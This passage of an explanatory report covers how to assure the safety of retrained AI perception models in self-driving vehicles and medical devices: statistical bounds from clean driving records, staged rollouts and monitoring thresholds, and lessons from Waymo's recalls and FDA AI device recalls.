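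Incremental verification reuses some of this work after the network changes. The software can often start from the way it divided the old problem, which saves time. Occasionally the old result carries over. Suppose the proof showed that the confidence score never falls below 0.72, and the certified core needs at least 0.6. If the engineers can also prove that the new weights change the score by at most 0.05 for any of those images, the score stays at 0.67 or above. If the change could be as large as 0.2, they have to verify the new network.

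The method works best for small, controlled changes, such as rounding the weights so that the network runs faster. Retraining on thousands of night-time images can change every weight, so the manufacturer may be able to reuse the method but should not count on the original conclusion still holding. A transferred proof also covers no more than the original did. It applies to variations of chosen images, not to every new pedestrian the detector will encounter.

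## Releasing in stages, monitoring and withdrawing

A retrained detector that has passed its offline tests still has no record on the road. The previous version's record may not apply to it, although the manufacturer would like to count those miles in its favour. Even if the record does apply, months of driving without hurting anyone prove less about safety than most people expect.

### What a clean record proves

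Suppose a version drives n miles without causing a death. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of seeing none is:

P(no deaths) = e^(−λn)

Any rate that makes this probability smaller than 5% is hard to reconcile with the clean record, so the manufacturer can rule it out with 95% confidence. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains possible:

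λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this bound to American traffic in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. The US rate in 2024 was about 1.20, so the fleet would need 250 million miles without a death, or about 395 million with one.

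Suppose the 1,000 vehicles in the invented fleet work as taxis and drive 50,000 miles a year each, almost seven times as far as in the earlier example about safety performance indicators. With monthly updates, each version gathers about 4.2 million miles. If nobody dies over that distance, the result rules out only death rates above roughly 72 per 100 million miles, which is 60 times the human rate. The fleet would take five years to drive 250 million miles and would use 60 versions of the detector in that time.

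Injuries are more frequent than deaths, so injury rates can be tested sooner. RAND puts reported injuries in 2013 at 77 per 100 million miles. If a version injured nobody during its month, the upper bound on its injury rate would be just below that figure, but a single injury would push the bound above it. The bound also assumes that future driving resembles past driving.

### Carrying miles over to the next version

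Adding up the miles of successive versions treats them as one system, an assumption that retraining puts in doubt. The manufacturer can instead include that doubt in the calculation. Suppose the old version's record gives 95% confidence that its injury rate is below some limit, and offline tests make an assessor 90% sure that the new version is no worse. The assessor can then be at least 85% confident that the new version's rate is below the limit, because the 5% and 10% doubts add up in the worst case. The doubts keep adding up with each update. If the assessor is 99% sure about each of twelve updates in a year, the minimum confidence falls from the original 95% to 83%.

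Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop and colleagues at City, University of London have studied such problems with conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a full probability distribution for the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. Few assessors can justify a full distribution, so the conservative method requires only a partial belief and uses the least favourable distribution that fits it.

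In a simple case, the assessor starts with confidence θ that the new version's rate is no higher than ε, and wants to claim that it is no higher than a larger rate, p. After n miles without an event, the confidence in that claim is at least:

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

The last term is the worst case, in which the true rate is just above p and a clean record is most likely to hide it. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the new detector causes at most one serious injury per ten million miles, and wants to claim at most one per million. A clean month raises confidence in that claim from 90% to 99.7%. For deaths, suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the rate is at most half the human rate, and wants to claim only that it is no higher than the human rate. The same month raises confidence in that claim from 90% to 90.2%. Nearly all of the confidence about deaths therefore has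 to come from the safety case and the tests before release.

*On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2020) shows that an assessor who is certain the new software is better can still be too optimistic if they start from the old software's distribution of event rates, even though doing so seems cautious. Suppose the old version was equally likely to have a rate of 0.1 or ten events per million miles, and retraining would reduce a rate of ten to one but leave a rate of 0.1 unchanged. At a rate of ten, an event would almost certainly occur within a million miles, but at a rate of one, there is a 37% chance that none would. After a million miles without an event, an assessor who used the old distribution would put the chance that the new version has the higher of its two possible rates at about one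 in 20,000, when the correct figure is 29%.

Published studies of Waymo's crash record generally pool software versions. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who work at Waymo, examined 7.14 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles up to October 2023. They reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles overall, or about three crashes, which is too few to divide among software releases. Pooling is a fair way to judge whether Waymo's service, including the practice of updating its software, was safe over the period, but it provides much weaker evidence that any one release was safe, especially the latest.

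### From shadow running to the whole fleet

Because the record of earlier versions is such weak evidence about the new one, the manufacturer has to gather evidence about the new version while limiting the harm it could do. It can begin with shadow running, in which the new detector runs alongside the old one on the vehicle's computer and receives the same images, but only the old one can trigger the brakes. Engineers then examine the cases where the two detectors' outputs differ.

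With the 250,000 pedestrians a month assumed earlier and 4% disagreement, a week of shadow running across the fleet would produce about 2,300 cases to review. Unlike replay, shadow running uses this week's streets and weather, but it needs a computer with enough spare capacity for two networks. Like replay, it can't show what would have happened next when the new version would have braked and the old one drove on. It also doesn't find pedestrians that both versions missed.

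The manufacturer next releases the new version to a small share of the fleet, where it controls the vehicles. These vehicles should cover the same streets and hours as the others. If the manufacturer picks 50 cars that mostly work in the suburbs by day, it will learn little about unlit crossings in the city. If nothing alarming happens, the manufacturer expands the release in steps until every vehicle has the new version. Otherwise, it can stop the expansion, return the vehicles to the old version (rollback) or restrict where they drive.

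Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini gave this practice a mathematical basis in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. Before each stage, the manufacturer needs confidence only that the next, limited stretch of driving will be safe. If it is, that record supports a longer stretch. A version that kills someone every million miles on average would have about a 5% chance of causing a death in a week on 5% of the invented fleet, compared with 62% on the whole fleet. The limited release would therefore also fail to expose the problem about 95% of the time, unless less serious events gave a warning.

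### How much a limited release can detect

Suppose the manufacturer releases the new detector to 5% of the fleet for a week. Those 50 vehicles drive about 48,000 miles. The manufacturer counts emergency braking for a pedestrian as a warning event. This normally happens once per 10,000 miles, so the manufacturer expects about five events and decides to stop the release if there are ten.

If events are independent, a version no worse than the old one has a 2.5% chance of reaching ten events. A version that doubles the rate has only a 49% chance, so the manufacturer would release about half of such versions to the whole fleet. The table shows the same calculation for other shares, with each limit set to keep false alarms at or below roughly 2.5%.

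| Share of fleet for one week | Miles | Events normally expected | Stop at | False alarms | Catches a 50% rise | Catches a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,600 | 1 | 4 | 1.7% | 6% | 13% |
| 5% | 48,000 | 5 | 10 | 2.5% | 19% | 49% |
| 20% | 192,000 | 19 | 29 | 2.2% | 51% | 95% |
| 100% | 962,000 | 96 | 117 | 2.1% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A 20% release would catch nearly every doubling, but a version that doubled the rate would cause about 19 extra events in the week instead of five. The manufacturer could reasonably use both stages, starting with a 5% release to catch gross failures and then moving to 20% to catch a doubling.

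It could also stop earlier. A limit of eight events in the 5% stage would catch a doubling 74% of the time, but it would also raise false alarms in 11% of good releases, or one or two a year. That trade-off seems worthwhile, because a false alarm delays one update while a missed doubling exposes the public to a worse detector.

A fixed limit also doesn't account for changes in driving conditions. If a week of heavy rain doubles the event rate in every vehicle, a good version will trip the ten-event limit half the time. The manufacturer should therefore compare the 50 vehicles with others running the old version on similar routes in the same week. This comparison removes most of the effect of the weather but adds some statistical uncertainty.

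### What monitoring needs

These comparisons work only if the manufacturer knows which version each vehicle was running. It has to record the detector's weights, the certified core's version, the maps and when each vehicle switched versions. For medical devices, IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) calls for traceable records of training data and model versions. It also lists changes in a third party's general-purpose model as a cause of declining performance, so a device manufacturer that builds on such a model has to record the model's version too.

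Each event also needs an outcome label, a judgement of what happened. Emergency braking may occur because the detector picked up a person late or because a child ran into the road. A reviewer can often tell which from the recording, but a police report or an injury claim may arrive weeks later, after the limited release has ended. For the hypothetical CT software, the label is the patient's final diagnosis. If the radiologist saw the software's marks before making that diagnosis, the label partly reflects those marks.

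The manufacturer should break the results down by subgroup, but a short release produces few events in each one. If a fifth of warning events normally happen after dark, the 5% release should produce only about one such event. For night driving, it is therefore about as weak a test as the 1% release in the table and would detect a doubling of the event rate about 13% of the time. The manufacturer could assign more of the 50 vehicles to night shifts, or keep the release small until the vehicles have driven enough miles at night.

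Monitoring also requires limits that trigger action, which the manufacturer should write down before the release. For example, the tenth warning event might stop the expansion, and any injury might stop it until a review is complete. Somebody on duty needs the authority to act on those limits without waiting for a meeting. Otherwise the vehicles will keep driving, and more events may occur, while people discuss what to do.

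Public authorities can't yet fill gaps in this work. Connected Automated Driving explains that the periodic technical inspections of European cars were not designed for complex automated driving.

### Counting what the vehicle did not see

The most dangerous detector errors are also the hardest to count, because the vehicle keeps no record of a pedestrian it never detected. Reviewing random footage would give an unbiased count, but it would take a lot of time. On the invented figures, the fleet meets one pedestrian about every 17 miles, so a detector that misses one in 1,000 would miss one about every 17,000 miles. At an average of 25 miles an hour, a reviewer would have to watch about 670 hours of video to find each miss.

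Some misses can be found later. If the detector first reports a pedestrian at ten metres, software can check the earlier frames and find that the person was visible at thirty. This catches late detections, but not pedestrians the detector never reported.

A second sensor can help estimate the rest. Suppose the detector finds 9,500 pedestrians, a radar finds 9,000, and 8,600 appear on both lists. Together, the two sensors have found 9,900 different people. If they miss people independently, the estimated total is 9,500 × 9,000 / 8,600, or about 9,940, which leaves about 40 people that neither sensor found. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. If rain makes both sensors miss the same people, the true number will be higher than the estimate, and the counts alone can't show this.

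Records kept by other people, such as school districts, road crews and police officers, don't depend on the vehicle's sensors. These groups notice what a vehicle did even if its own logs look normal, and they have played a large part in the recent recalls.

### The school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and wait until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's vehicles sometimes stopped and then drove on too early. In its recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the error to a release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The vehicles had long had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a waiting vehicle as being in the bus's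 way and moved it.

The feature that made the vehicle drive on was therefore old, and a change elsewhere had made it dangerous. This is a real case of the hidden coupling that worries supporters of whole-system certification. The filing does not describe the change as retraining, but a retrained model could cause the same problem.

Waymo had released the August version widely by mid-September. On 22 September, field monitoring detected what the company later identified as the first event. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided on an urgent fix outside the normal release schedule, and the fix reached all 3,067 vehicles in stages between 5 and 17 November. The rollout finished eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

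A small trial would probably have missed the problem. According to NHTSA, Waymo was driving about two million miles a week at the time, so the 12 citations came from roughly 15 million miles. A trial of 48,000 miles would have had about a 4% chance of producing even one citation. Rehearsing encounters with school buses would have been far more efficient, but somebody would first have had to suspect that the new predictions could affect those encounters.

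NHTSA, by contrast, opened its investigation after a media report of a single incident, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents itself. Five of them came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to a letter from the district's lawyer reported by The Robot Report.

Incidents continued after the repair. In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting the software's priorities could not have prevented the assistant's mistake. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, judged that the recall had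 not fully addressed the issue.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). Both statements can be true. Citations are an incomplete count because they depend on somebody noticing and reporting the vehicle. The repair may also have removed the fault it targeted while other causes remained.

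### Closed freeway lanes and flooded roads

The construction-zone recall is a clearer case of a repair that failed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo vehicles drove past closure signs into planned freeway works. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given priority to avoiding other hazards.

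Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June. Eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California barred the vehicles from its freeways starting 11 November, citing repeated incursions despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall in November (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). Nobody reported a collision or an injury in the autumn incidents.

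These incidents came in clusters because the vehicles run the same software and meet the same closure. That undermines the calculation for the invented trial, which assumed independent events. If warning events came in groups of five, at the same average rate, a version no worse than the old one would reach the ten-event limit about 25% of the time instead of 2.5%. The manufacturer should therefore count a cluster at one place and time as one event when it tests for a higher rate, but still investigate each cluster.

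In the flood recall, Waymo acted much faster because it did not wait for new software. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle detected possibly impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places where fast roads were more likely to flood. In May, when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) for 3,791 vehicles, it was still developing the final remedy. Improving the perception score alone would not have solved the problem, because the vehicle had detected the water.

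Waymo could act within a day partly because it owns its vehicles and knows which software each one runs. A manufacturer that sells cars to the public has to reach owners who may postpone an update or park in a garage without a signal.

Outsiders get information from recall filings late. In May 2025 Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) with NHTSA for 1,212 vehicles whose software could let them hit gates, chains and similar barriers. The recall covered software that predated a release of 7 November 2024, six months before the filing.

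### Recalls of AI medical devices

The best evidence on medical devices covers many products but gives less detail on each. In a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized up to November 2024 and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization.

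Early recalls support close monitoring in the first months, but they don't show that learned models caused the errors. A recall of an AI device can concern its conventional software or its hardware, and the study did not compare retrained versions with their predecessors. Only about 6% of the devices were recalled, but this is weak evidence of safety because a missed diagnosis may never be traced to the software. For example, hospital staff who find a bleed a day late may conclude that the scan was difficult to read.

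The IMDRF warns that users' over-reliance on a device may develop over time and go unnoticed in testing or early use. A retrained CT model could therefore pass a month-long trial in a few hospitals before radiologists had begun to rely on it too much.

### When going back is dangerous

Rollback is often the natural response to a bad release. The school-bus behaviour appeared only with the August release, so restoring the previous version would probably have removed it, but would also have undone the release's other changes. Waymo wrote a fix instead. In the flood and construction recalls, the affected software went back to March 2022, so Waymo had no recent version without the fault to restore.

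Rolling back to an old version can also bring back a hazard that the new one removed. If the invented manufacturer withdraws its night-image update because of needless braking on wet roads, late recognitions of people in dark clothing on unlit crossings rise from six to 16 a month. If the update was the remedy for a recall, rolling it back restores the defect that the manufacturer promised to repair. The manufacturer would then do better to keep the new version and avoid wet roads at night until it has a correction, or to take the vehicles out of service during those hours.

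Qin and colleagues point out that rolling back ordinary software restores a known good state, whereas a learned module's competence depends on surroundings that may have changed since it was trained. A detector that was excellent in March may not have been trained on the scooters that appeared in June. Other parts of the vehicle may also have changed. If engineers have since adjusted the core's confidence threshold to suit the new detector, restoring the old one creates a combination that nobody has tested.

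Restoring the whole earlier set of software avoids that mismatch, but it may also restore a security weakness that attackers now know about. In a hospital, reverting changes the pattern of errors again, just as radiologists are learning the new one. Withdrawing the software completely also carries a risk, because urgent scans may wait longer for a radiologist.

A vehicle should change its detector only while parked, so even an urgent rollback needs a safe way to stop each vehicle first. If hundreds of taxis stop in the road at once, they can block ambulances.

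The manufacturer can prepare for most of this. Each month, when it tests the new detector, it can also run the previous detector on recent recordings with the current core and check that the vehicles can install that detector. If the previous detector no longer passes, the manufacturer knows before the release that its fallback will have to be restricting where the vehicles drive.
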